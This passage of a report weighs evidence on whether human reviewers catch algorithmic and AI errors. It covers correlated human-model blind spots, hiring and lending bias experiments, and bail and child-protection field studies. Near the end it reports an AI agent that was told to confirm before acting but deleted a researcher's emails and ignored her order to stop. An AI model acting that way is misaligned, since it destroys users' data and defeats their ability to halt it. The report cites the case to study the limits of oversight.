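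Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Epping and colleagues found that majority votes among the students usually reduced errors, but at 10% prevalence they increased the share of cancerous cells missed. If each reviewer independently misses 60% of errors, a majority vote of three misses 65%. Letting any one reviewer's objection decide would lower this to 22%, but only if the three don't tend to miss the same cases, and it would also cause more false alarms.

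## Do reviewers share the machine's blind spots?

A second check catches only errors that the checker does not also make. If a program tends to miss tumours hidden by dense tissue and radiologists tend to miss the same ones, a radiologist's review will leave most of those tumours undetected, however good she is with other scans. A shared blind spot is an error that the machine and its overseer tend to make on the same cases. Critics of human oversight expect many shared blind spots, because people and AI systems often learn from the same records and serve the same institutions.

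Suppose a program answers a yes-or-no question and is wrong in 10% of cases. A reviewer who judges the same cases without seeing its answers is wrong in 20%. If their errors are independent, the reviewer is still right in 80% of the cases the program gets wrong, so both are wrong in only 2% of all cases.

Errors often coincide more than that. A correlation measures how strongly: it is 0 for independent errors and rises as the two fail on more of the same cases. If the program's error rate is e, the reviewer's is r and the correlation is φ, the share of cases that both get wrong is:

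e × r + φ√[e(1 − e) × r(1 − r)]

If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the program and the reviewer are both wrong in 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 8%, of cases. The reviewer is still right 80% of the time overall, but she can stop only a fifth of the program's errors.

| Correlation | Cases both get wrong | Share of the program's errors that the reviewer gets right | Disagreements per 100 cases | Disagreements in which the program is wrong |
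|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 80% | 26 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 5.6% | 44% | 19 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 20% | 14 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 10% | 0% | 10 | 0 |

The third column shows the most she could achieve, because she also has to know when she is right. She is less accurate than the program, so if she overrode it at every disagreement, the error rate would rise to her own 20% regardless of the correlation. An organisation could instead settle disagreements with a further test. If the errors were independent, it would test 26 of every 100 cases and find eight of the program's errors. At a correlation of 0.5, it would test 14 and find two.

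### How much errors overlap

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human and model errors overlap on 3,957 questions of the kind that overseers of AI might face, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. Groups of three people, deciding by vote, were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was right on 65.3%. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, the groups were right only 36.7% of the time. The correlation between human and model errors was about 0.41.

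That still leaves room for correction. The groups were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all questions, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would reach 78% accuracy. Shi and colleagues tried 260 set-ups that used measures of confidence to choose between the two answers. Even with the best rule for each set-up, accuracy was on average 0.3 percentage points lower than using the better source alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an earlier study, found that people were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items, and that combining their judgements added 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy.

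The pattern also varied by subject: people corrected the model relatively well on questions about deception, but on questions about bias and fairness, the people were often wrong and the model was right. This casts some doubt on the idea that human reviewers can be relied on to supply the values. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that both people and models find difficult, so these figures may not apply to easier tasks.

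*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people and language models also tended to make errors in the same direction when forecasting, strongly on one set of questions and more modestly on another. The researchers instructed the models to anticipate human mistakes, argue against the human view or rely on different information, but none of these instructions reliably removed the overlap.

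In medicine, *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals measure how often their clinicians and a language model get the same cases wrong before adopting the model. Clinicians at each hospital would record a diagnosis before seeing the model's, and evaluators would count the cases that only the clinician, only the model or both got wrong. In the paper's invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8%, only the model in 6% and both in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, so joint errors are 2.1 times as common as expected by chance.

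That ratio sounds worse than it is. The clinician in the example is still right in 80% of the cases the model gets wrong, and the correlation between their errors is only about 0.1. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if joint failures exceed 1.2 times the chance rate. At these error rates, even a pair with independent errors would pass that test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could prove independence to this standard, so it may be more useful to report how often clinicians are right when the model is wrong.

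### Where the overlap comes from

Reviewers and machines can make the same mistakes because some cases are harder for both. Amoei and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed on the same tests much more often than they would have by chance, although engineers had assumed that separate teams would make separate mistakes. Mammogram lesions that radiologists find difficult also tend to be difficult for AI.

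A reviewer and an AI may also work from the same record. If an X-ray doesn't show a fracture, neither a radiologist nor a program can find it there. In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The radiologists treated the predictions as separate evidence, although they came from the same images. A radiologist who suspects pneumonia because of a faint shadow may feel surer when the AI reports pneumonia too, but both may be reacting to the same misleading shadow.

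The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. The predictions helped when the AI was very confident and did harm when it was uncertain. Radiologists counted the same evidence twice and also gave the AI too little weight overall.

Institutions create overlap between a model's blind spots and its reviewers' when they train the model on their own past decisions, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check. If the model picks up the staff's prejudices, a reviewer trained in the same office might find its flags reasonable. Wider social prejudices can also reach both the model, through its data, and the reviewer, through upbringing.

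Reviewers can also acquire the machine's errors by working with it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants sorted images by whether they contained more dark or light cells. People made almost no mistakes on most images. But the AI gave wrong advice on one type of image, and people who saw its advice made more mistakes on that type than people working alone.

A follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, found that a warning reduced the effect. Even without the warning, 82% of people later reported noticing errors, compared with 93% of those who received it. People who accepted more of the AI's bad advice also tended to rate the AI as more helpful.

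Reviewers may accept advice that matches what they already believe and question advice that doesn't. Researchers call this selective adherence. It weakens oversight most where the machine and the reviewer share a bias, because the reviewer sees no reason to object.

### An experiment on hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany play the part of applicants. The applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for job performance. They also received money that tripled in value and decided how much to return, as a stand-in for repaying a loan.

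The researchers trained two types of model on the results. The "fair" type used an applicant's age, education, income and interview score. The "generic" type also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. One group decided alone, another saw recommendations from a fair model, and the third from a generic model. The professionals earned more if an applicant they had chosen had done well. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, so these overseers knew what they were supposed to correct.

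| Advice | Professionals | Effect of gender on choices | Effect of nationality on choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair model | 474 | Bias against men disappeared | Bias remained |
| Generic model | 477 | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, but they did not follow either very closely. Even when a model graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But the generic model still changed the outcome, so a low rate of agreement with a system does not prove that reviewers are resisting its bias.

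On nationality, the professionals as a whole already leaned the same way as the generic model, so there was little reason to expect them to correct it. On gender, they leaned the opposite way, so their own bias might have offset the model's. Instead, the model influenced them strongly enough to turn their preference for women into a preference for men.

The evidence for selective adherence is less clear. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences and followed the generic model more when it matched those preferences. But the preferences they had stated beforehand affected their choices equally in all three groups. The professionals seem to have added their preferences to the machine's advice, without the advice making those preferences stronger or weaker.

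Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest why a professional might let discrimination pass. They saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. The generic model in the experiment was also more accurate than the fair model (91% versus 85% for hiring), so following it could look like good business. An overseer may notice that a system discriminates and still not see this as an error to correct. The participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions turned out well.

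Thirteen volunteers can't represent a profession, and choosing people to add up numbers is very different from hiring an accountant. Each professional also saw only 12 pairs, too few to reveal much of a pattern. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the Commission's EU Policy Lab, nevertheless draws the broad conclusion that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination, and it calls for an integrated system that addresses both human and AI biases. The experiment supports that conclusion well, but it did not test an integrated system.

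### Errors that reviewers leave in place

Reviewers can make a system less fair even when the system doesn't use race or gender. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) describes an early experiment in which 554 online workers in the United States were each asked to predict whether 25 defendants would miss their trial or be arrested again if released. Some workers saw only a description of each defendant, which included race, while others also saw a risk score from a model that did not use race.

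The score reduced the rate of false positives, defendants whom people wrongly predicted would break the terms of their release, from 17.7% to 14.8%. The model alone did better, with 10.1%. But the workers used the score differently for Black and white defendants. When the score was higher than people's usual estimate, it influenced predictions about Black defendants 25.9% more strongly than predictions about white defendants. Workers also predicted a higher risk than the score did in 30% of predictions about Black defendants, compared with 22% for white defendants.

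Part of the explanation is again that the workers and the model relied on the same facts. Workers raised their predictions for defendants with more previous arrests and convictions, which the model had already taken into account. Black defendants in the sample had more of these on average, so counting arrests and convictions twice raised their predicted risk further. Workers could not detect such problems. Their ratings of the model's accuracy and fairness were not significantly related to how accurate or fair it had been on the cases they saw, and more confident workers made worse predictions.

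These were laypeople, and judges might behave differently. Researchers have looked for similar racial disparities in real bail and child-protection decisions.

A more recent experiment gave experts a task where the right answer was hard to miss. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 for a student's work, using a list that showed which of the student's five answers were correct. The mark was too harsh for some teachers' samples, which deserved 8, and too lenient for the rest, which deserved 2. The researchers told teachers, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system.

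When a harsh mark supposedly came from a colleague, teachers' revised marks were about 1.4 points from the fair mark. When the same mark supposedly came from an AI, they were 22% further away, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. The label made no significant difference for lenient marks, so teachers deferred more to the AI than to a colleague only when the error hurt the student.

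Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of a competent grader. This explanation is tentative, because teachers gave their opinions of the grader after revising the mark, and they rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both situations. The effect was also modest, at 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, and each teacher marked only one piece of work. But the experiment rules out ignorance as the main explanation, since teachers had a list of what the student had got right. In ordinary marking, they would have to work this out themselves, which might make them defer more or judge more independently.

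If other professionals behave similarly, the errors that reviewers leave uncorrected will disproportionately affect people the system treats too severely. A benefits office or university that measured only its reviewers' overall hit rate would miss this pattern.

### When recruiters made the lists fairer

The most favourable evidence on bias comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, a system has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026). They divided women's chance of being selected by men's, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances.

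| How candidates were selected | Ratio of women's chance to men's |
|---|---|
| The system's top recommendations, without a recruiter | 0.699 |
| Recruiters searching without using the recommendations | 0.813 |
| Recruiters using the recommendations and then searching | 0.854 |
| Only the candidates they chose from the recommendations | 0.791 |
| Only the candidates they found in the later searches | 0.876 |

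Recruiters who used the system produced the most balanced lists. But the candidates they chose from its recommendations were a less balanced group than those other recruiters found by searching alone. The final lists were more balanced because the recruiters then ran their own searches and added candidates they had not chosen from the recommendations. A reviewer who could only accept or reject recommendations could not have done this.

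Kaya and Bogers think seeing the recommendations may have improved the later searches, but the study can't establish this because recruiters chose when to use the system. The system's lists were slightly more balanced for the vacancies where they used it, with a ratio of 0.710, which implies roughly 0.68 where they skipped it. The two sets of vacancies therefore differed before recruiters chose any candidates, which could explain much of the gap between 0.813 and 0.854.

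Unlike most overseers, the Jobindex recruiters also could not see candidates' names, photographs, ages or genders, so they had less opportunity to act on prejudice. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw every applicant's gender and nationality. Even at Jobindex, women remained under-represented among contacted candidates in about 85% of job categories. The comparison includes everyone with a CV in the database, whether or not they were qualified for the vacancy, so some of the imbalance may reflect differences in training or experience.

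### Reviewers who know something different

Defenders of human oversight can reply that shared blind spots depend on who the reviewers are and what they know. In the worked example, the reviewer can stop 44% of the program's errors instead of 20% if the correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Halving her error rate would have about the same effect, but giving her different information may be easier.

Agarwal and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that people add most when they have information the machine lacks. Some radiologists received the patient's clinical history, including vital signs, laboratory results and the referring doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray, none of which the AI had. This history improved the radiologists' average performance, but the AI's predictions did not. However, the researchers judged performance by the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists,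 so any mistake that the whole profession tends to make would have counted as correct.

A person also complements an AI system better than another AI system does. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared how well people and models could tell whether images offered as legal evidence were synthetic. People's results correlated with each model's at 0.26 to 0.34, while the models' results correlated with each other at 0.66 to 0.84. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written medical cases that also found that physicians differed more from models than models did from each other.

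Much of this advantage can disappear once people see the machine's answer. Shi and colleagues showed some participants three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short explanation. On questions Sonnet got wrong, these participants were 20.6% accurate, compared with 36.7% for people without help. On questions Sonnet got right, they were 7.3 points more accurate than people without help. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so that figure alone would hide the loss of useful corrections. Shi and colleagues did not randomly assign participants to the two conditions, which weakens the comparison.

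Letting participants pick from a list of answers did little to reduce the overlap between their mistakes and Sonnet's. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, they chose the right one only 11% of the time in a test on deception and 16% of the time in a test on values.

People can also influence the machine's answers. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which a clinician and a model each listed possible diagnoses. When the model answered after the clinician, it repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When it answered first, its list included all of them in only 3%. A hospital that asked the model for a second opinion after the clinician had answered might mistake repetition for independent confirmation.

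Amoei and colleagues therefore want clinicians to record their judgement before they see the model's, and a second, independent clinician to settle disagreements. The second step matters because participants in the heart-sound trial who judged first often abandoned right answers after seeing the AI's. If someone else settles the disagreement, the first reviewer's judgement at least stands long enough for a possible error to be noticed.

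Choosing reviewers from different backgrounds might reduce prejudice. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, Italians tended to prefer Italian applicants and Germans tended to prefer German ones, so a panel with members from both countries might cancel out some of the bias. The researchers did not test panels, and a mixed panel would not remove a bias its members share. If they all put the company's interests first, as the interviewed professionals did, they could still approve discrimination that appears to benefit the company.

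## What happens when officials oversee algorithms in real cases?

In most of the experiments described so far, a reviewer's mistake harmed nobody. But judges have used algorithmic risk scores for years to help decide whom to jail, and child-protection workers have used them to help decide which families to investigate. Studies of these decisions have found very different results. Many judges in one American city might have done better by choosing at random. Social workers in Colorado, however, seem to have kept children out of hospital with the help of a score they often disregarded.

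### Bail judges who override the algorithm

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or committing a new crime, and recommended release or detention. Judges saw both the score and the recommendation but could ignore them. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

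Some judges override an algorithm because they are more lenient than its designers, and such overrides are not errors. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if she had released the 80% with the lowest scores. To infer how detained defendants would have behaved if released, they used the results of judges who released nearly everyone, which was possible because the court assigned cases more or less at random.

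By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or faced a new arrest by 2.4 percentage points, to about 16%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, although the margin of error is wide (roughly 40% to 97%).

Another of the study's estimates suggests that the judges sorted defendants poorly. If they had released everyone, 14.7% would have missed court or been arrested again, compared with 15.9% of those they actually released. If accurate, this means that the people they detained were less risky than the people they released. The estimate is too imprecise to establish that, but it provides no evidence that the judges were detaining the riskier defendants.

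Judges' other goals are unlikely to explain these figures, because the law in this city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. The result also hardly changed when the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its harm to society. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Rambachan that gave a lower figure, using different bail data and assuming less about what judges want. It estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. That is a minimum, so it is compatible with the higher figure.

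### What the better judges attended to

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. To find out what set good judges apart, Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 into a stronger and a weaker group. The division is loose, because the stronger group includes every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. Even so, the groups differed clearly:

| | Stronger judges | Weaker judges |
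|---|---|---|
| Change in misconduct rate compared with the algorithm | 1.5 points lower | 3.5 points higher |
| What they said mattered when setting cash bail | More weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources | More weight on demographic factors such as race |
| Conditions of release | More supervision, and more drug and alcohol conditions | More cash bail |
| Release rate after a shocking, unrelated case | No detectable change | 5.6 points lower |

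The shocking cases in the last row involved a different defendant, who was arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial. Such a case gives almost no information about the next defendant, but the weaker judges became harsher for several shifts afterwards. They were also less likely to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact was a good predictor of misconduct.

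The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the facts it had already considered in much the same way. They differed in how they used other information. For each group, the researchers built a model that imitated the judges' usual response to the algorithm's inputs. The stronger judges did better than their model, so the additional information was helping them. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, so they would have made better decisions by applying their own habits consistently and ignoring the rest of the file.

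Judges' performance was fairly stable over time, which suggests skill rather than luck. But the estimates for individual judges are too noisy for a court to reliably identify the good ones and let only them override the algorithm. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict who was good. The only characteristic that did was a career in law enforcement, as former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

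### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that gives a more favourable picture of human judgement. In a randomly chosen half of 1,891 cases, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American risk tool. It recommended either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return.

Seeing the tool's recommendation made the judge somewhat more likely to agree with it. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge could not see it and in about 25% when the judge could. But the judge required cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, and made no fewer mistakes with the recommendation. Even the best rule the researchers found for when to show it would have prevented only about one error per 100 cases.

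The tool alone would have done worse than the judge. It would have required cash bail from more people who, if released without it, would have returned to court and stayed out of trouble. For violent crime, it would also have made more errors overall. The data favoured the judge on violent crime if an unnecessary demand for bail was considered at least about a third as bad as a wrongful release, and on missed court dates if it was considered at least 1.6 times as bad. The data did not clearly favour the tool at any relative weighting of the two errors that the researchers tried.

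This result may not contradict the findings from the mid-Atlantic city, because the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they tested only how well the judges and the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's recommendations, which were for cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with 25% for the judge. A tool that recommends bail more often will almost inevitably recommend it for more people who don't need it. The Wisconsin result may therefore reflect where the tool's designers set the threshold for bail more than how well the tool predicts risk.

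Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases, and they present the results as an illustration of their method. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi infer from the lack of improvement that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. That is a reasonable reading of the wider literature, but results from one tool in one county are limited evidence for it.

### When a recommendation changes the decision

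In both places the judges often disagreed with the algorithm, so they were not rubber-stamping it. But a recommendation can influence a judge who doesn't find the prediction behind it informative. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. For defendants near the borderline, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40%.

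Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge risks. If a released person commits a crime, the judge is easier to blame for having gone against the recommendation than for having followed it. The mid-Atlantic data fit this explanation, with release rates falling by almost 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention. If Albright is right, an official's agreement with an algorithm is poor evidence that the algorithm persuaded them, and whoever sets the threshold for the recommendation has considerable power over cases that the official formally decides.

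### Sentencing, where judges have other goals

Sentencing judges in Virginia also responded to risk scores, giving longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to defendants with lower scores, according to an early version of the study by Stevenson and Doleac. Over time, however, the judges appeared to use the scores less. The published version found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

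Besides the age and racial patterns described earlier, judges were also more likely to give married or employed defendants a lighter sentence than the algorithm recommended. This could reflect a considered view of who deserves prison or has most to lose from it.

In simulations, strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration overall, despite longer sentences for young people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that reoffending would have risen slightly, though this estimate assumes that people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same score.

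Virginia's legislature had introduced the scores mainly to keep low-risk people out of prison. By overriding the scores, judges protected young defendants from a harsh feature of the algorithm, but they also frustrated a policy that elected representatives had chosen. Attention to the individual case conflicted with democratic control here, and we cannot settle which should prevail by measuring accuracy.

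### An accidental test in child protection

When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a hotline worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, workers have seen a score from 1 to 20 that combines the predicted risk that the authorities will remove the child from home with the predicted risk of another report. If the predicted risk of removal is very high, the system labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

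Some time after launch, the county discovered that a fault had caused the system to read some of the family's records as zeros, so workers had seen wrong scores in some cases. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to test whether people notice errors in real cases, where planting errors would be unethical. They recalculated the scores for about 11,800 reports and compared the corrected scores with workers' decisions.

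Workers were good at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. These decisions also look sound in hindsight. Investigators found grounds to provide services for more than half of the families they visited whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other cases in that range.

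Scores that were too high caused more trouble. Workers overrode the system and did not investigate in 43% of the cases it had labelled mandatory by mistake, compared with 34% of all cases labelled mandatory, so they were only modestly better at rejecting the wrong labels. The need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged them from overriding. At lower scores, they showed little sign of noticing that a score was too high.

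De-Arteaga and colleagues give a plausible explanation for the successes. Workers could still open the county's records, which contained the correct information, and they had heard the details of the call. They had also learned to read those records before the score existed. Errors of this kind were easier to catch because anyone who looked at the file could find the facts the system had missed. If the records had been complete and the model had learned the wrong pattern from them, checking the file would have helped much less.

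A common worry is that officials use overrides selectively against minorities. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an earlier study by Albright, which found that Kentucky judges setting bail overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. They found no comparable pattern in Allegheny, where investigation rates fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children after the county introduced the tool.

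### The Colorado trial

The most encouraging field evidence comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), which reports a trial in a large Colorado county. Child-protection teams could consult a similar score for a randomly chosen set of families. The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five people discussed each report until they agreed on whether to investigate. They recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

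The researchers then followed the children through hospital records from across the state. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect.

| Hospital visits from 30 days after the report | Average per child without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Emergency, urgent or trauma admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
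| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Avoidable emergency-room visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

None of the results in the table is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, but every estimate is in the same direction. A sixth measure, intentional injury, also fell, and an index combining all six fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills chose the six outcomes before the trial but not how to combine them, and some of the other methods they tried gave weaker results. The number of new reports about the same children did not change detectably. The trial provides reasonable evidence that the tool protected children, though the 21% figure could easily be too high.

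The teams achieved this without following the score. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without the tool, and children with high scores were hardly more likely to be visited than children with low ones. But with the tool, the visits went to children in greater need. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited with the tool, compared with 6% without it, and the children whom teams decided not to investigate later came to less harm. An agency that judged the tool by how often staff agreed with it would have concluded that they were ignoring it.

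This may have happened because teams with the score more often discussed who was in the household and what had changed since earlier reports, according to notes from the meetings. The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where uncertainty was recorded in the notes. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus on what the new report added.

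### Would the tool have done better alone?

The trial compared people with and without the tool, so it doesn't directly show how the algorithm would have done alone. The law didn't allow a group in which the algorithm made the decisions, so Grimon and Mills simulated one, assuming that the 30% of children with the highest scores would be investigated. They also assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that the children investigated by workers but not selected by the algorithm would have been just as well off without the visit.

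Even so, people using the tool did better than the tool alone unless a visit had an implausibly large effect. The difference was not statistically significant, so the paper's claim that the combination "would outperform" automation is stronger than its evidence on children's health. A second simulation tested a rule like Allegheny's, which pushes staff to investigate the highest scores. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams did not investigate, later harm was far above average without the tool but close to average with it, so a mandatory rule would have prevented little additional harm.

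Comparing who gets investigated requires fewer assumptions. The algorithm alone would have investigated Hispanic and low-income children considerably more often than the workers did. Workers without the tool investigated low-scoring Black children about 60 percentage points more often than other low-scoring children. With the tool, this gap nearly disappeared. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of the change is very uncertain, but here the workers and the algorithm seem to have had different weaknesses, and each partly offset the other's.

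### Why the results differ

No study isolates why the Colorado teams did well while most of the mid-Atlantic judges did worse than the algorithm. Access to information the algorithm lacked is probably part of the reason, but the judges had that too. Their reports listed each defendant's housing, detailed charges and signs of mental illness. The Colorado teams had the more useful advantage of knowing what their algorithm missed. It relied mainly on past records and could not use the new allegation. The teams therefore had the clear job of weighing that allegation, while the judges had to work out for themselves which extra details mattered.

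The setting may also have helped. The judges usually decided from the report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. In Colorado, about five people had to agree, which might prevent one member's reaction to a shocking case from deciding the next one. But Grimon and Mills could not compare teams with individuals, and larger teams did not protect children detectably better than smaller ones.

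The bail algorithm directly predicted the only thing judges were supposed to consider, so they had little room to override it for another reason. The Colorado algorithm predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home, but workers had to decide whether a visit would help. A child with a long history and a high score may already have a social worker, so another investigation might add nothing. When a prediction covers only part of what people must consider, they can improve on the decision without being better at predicting.

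The quality of the tool explains less than one might expect. Predictive quality is commonly measured as the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case that turns out badly than to one that doesn't. Guessing would achieve 50%. The Colorado tool achieved 76%, while bail tools typically achieve 64% to 73%, according to a review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite. People therefore seem to have added the most to one of the better tools. In Wisconsin, the more important weakness was probably the harsh threshold.

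The number of judges studied also matters. Grimon and Mills point out that an earlier analysis of the Wisconsin trial evaluated only one judge. In the mid-Atlantic city, the share of released defendants who got into trouble differed by more than six percentage points between the better and worse judges. The judge in a single-judge trial could have come from either end of that range.

These officials also behaved differently from the doctors in the medical experiments, who often accepted wrong advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign of over-reliance in courts. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where there is a correct answer that a person could see, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do. A radiologist who disagrees with a program may suspect that she has overlooked something, whereas a judge who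 disagrees with a forecast knows that forecasts are sometimes wrong and may never learn whether this one was.

### From risk scores to present AI

Most of the tools courts use are simple. The Public Safety Assessment adds up points for a defendant's age and criminal history, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one criminal-justice tool in use that relies on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. More sophisticated methods might not improve these predictions much if they use the same few facts. When Angelova and colleagues applied machine learning to the bail algorithm's inputs, misconduct fell by only a further 0.4 percentage points, though the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%.

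Present AI systems differ from the Colorado algorithm mainly in what they can read. That algorithm could not use the text of a new report because the text was not on the state's servers. A language model with access to it could consider the allegation, the family's history and the notes of earlier visits. It might then make better predictions, but the workers would lose the advantage of seeing information that the algorithm could not, which seems to have made them useful. Grimon and Mills suggest that agencies might deliberately withhold some information from an algorithm so that staff keep using their own expertise. That is harder to justify if an algorithm with the information would protect more children.

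Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a language model, Llama 3, on the Wisconsin cases. It recommended unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge imposed it. This is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable. The researchers also gave Llama 3 only the facts behind the existing risk score and no data on how earlier defendants had behaved. Different instructions might have changed how often it recommended bail. Still, the test shows that a general-purpose model can apply its own threshold when making a decision, which an agency would have to check before relying on the model.

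Another difference is that the Allegheny tool gave a score from 1 to 20 without reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues were unsure whether reasons would have helped. If workers had seen the inputs, they might have noticed the zeros and reported the fault. They might also have trusted the summary, stopped opening the records, and missed the errors that they in fact caught. This second possibility deserves more weight now than it did in 2016, because language models produce fluent summaries and reasons by default.

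Allegheny's workers had also learned to assess families before the tool gave them scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who joined later would be as good at spotting errors. They could not answer this because their data end in December 2017, 16 months after the tool was introduced.

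## Can people keep up with systems that act at volume and speed?

Colorado's child-protection teams discussed reports on 4,681 children in 17 months. A system that makes 10,000 decisions a day decides that many cases in half a day. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each decision, reviewing one day's output would take about 833 hours, or a full eight-hour day for 104 reviewers working without breaks.

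Human review is sometimes feasible even at such volumes. Spending five minutes on each of the 1.4 million benefit advances that DWP paid in 2024–25 would have taken roughly 70 people a year, which is not many for a national department. Scale is a stronger objection when each output matters little. Most of the small steps an AI agent takes while writing software, for example, are worth less than five minutes of a person's time.

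Speed is a separate problem because a person on the loop can interrupt a system only after noticing that something is wrong. If an agent deletes five emails a second and its user needs 20 seconds to notice and stop it, it will have deleted 100. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not help when an agent's actions are irreversible.

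### What a sample can find

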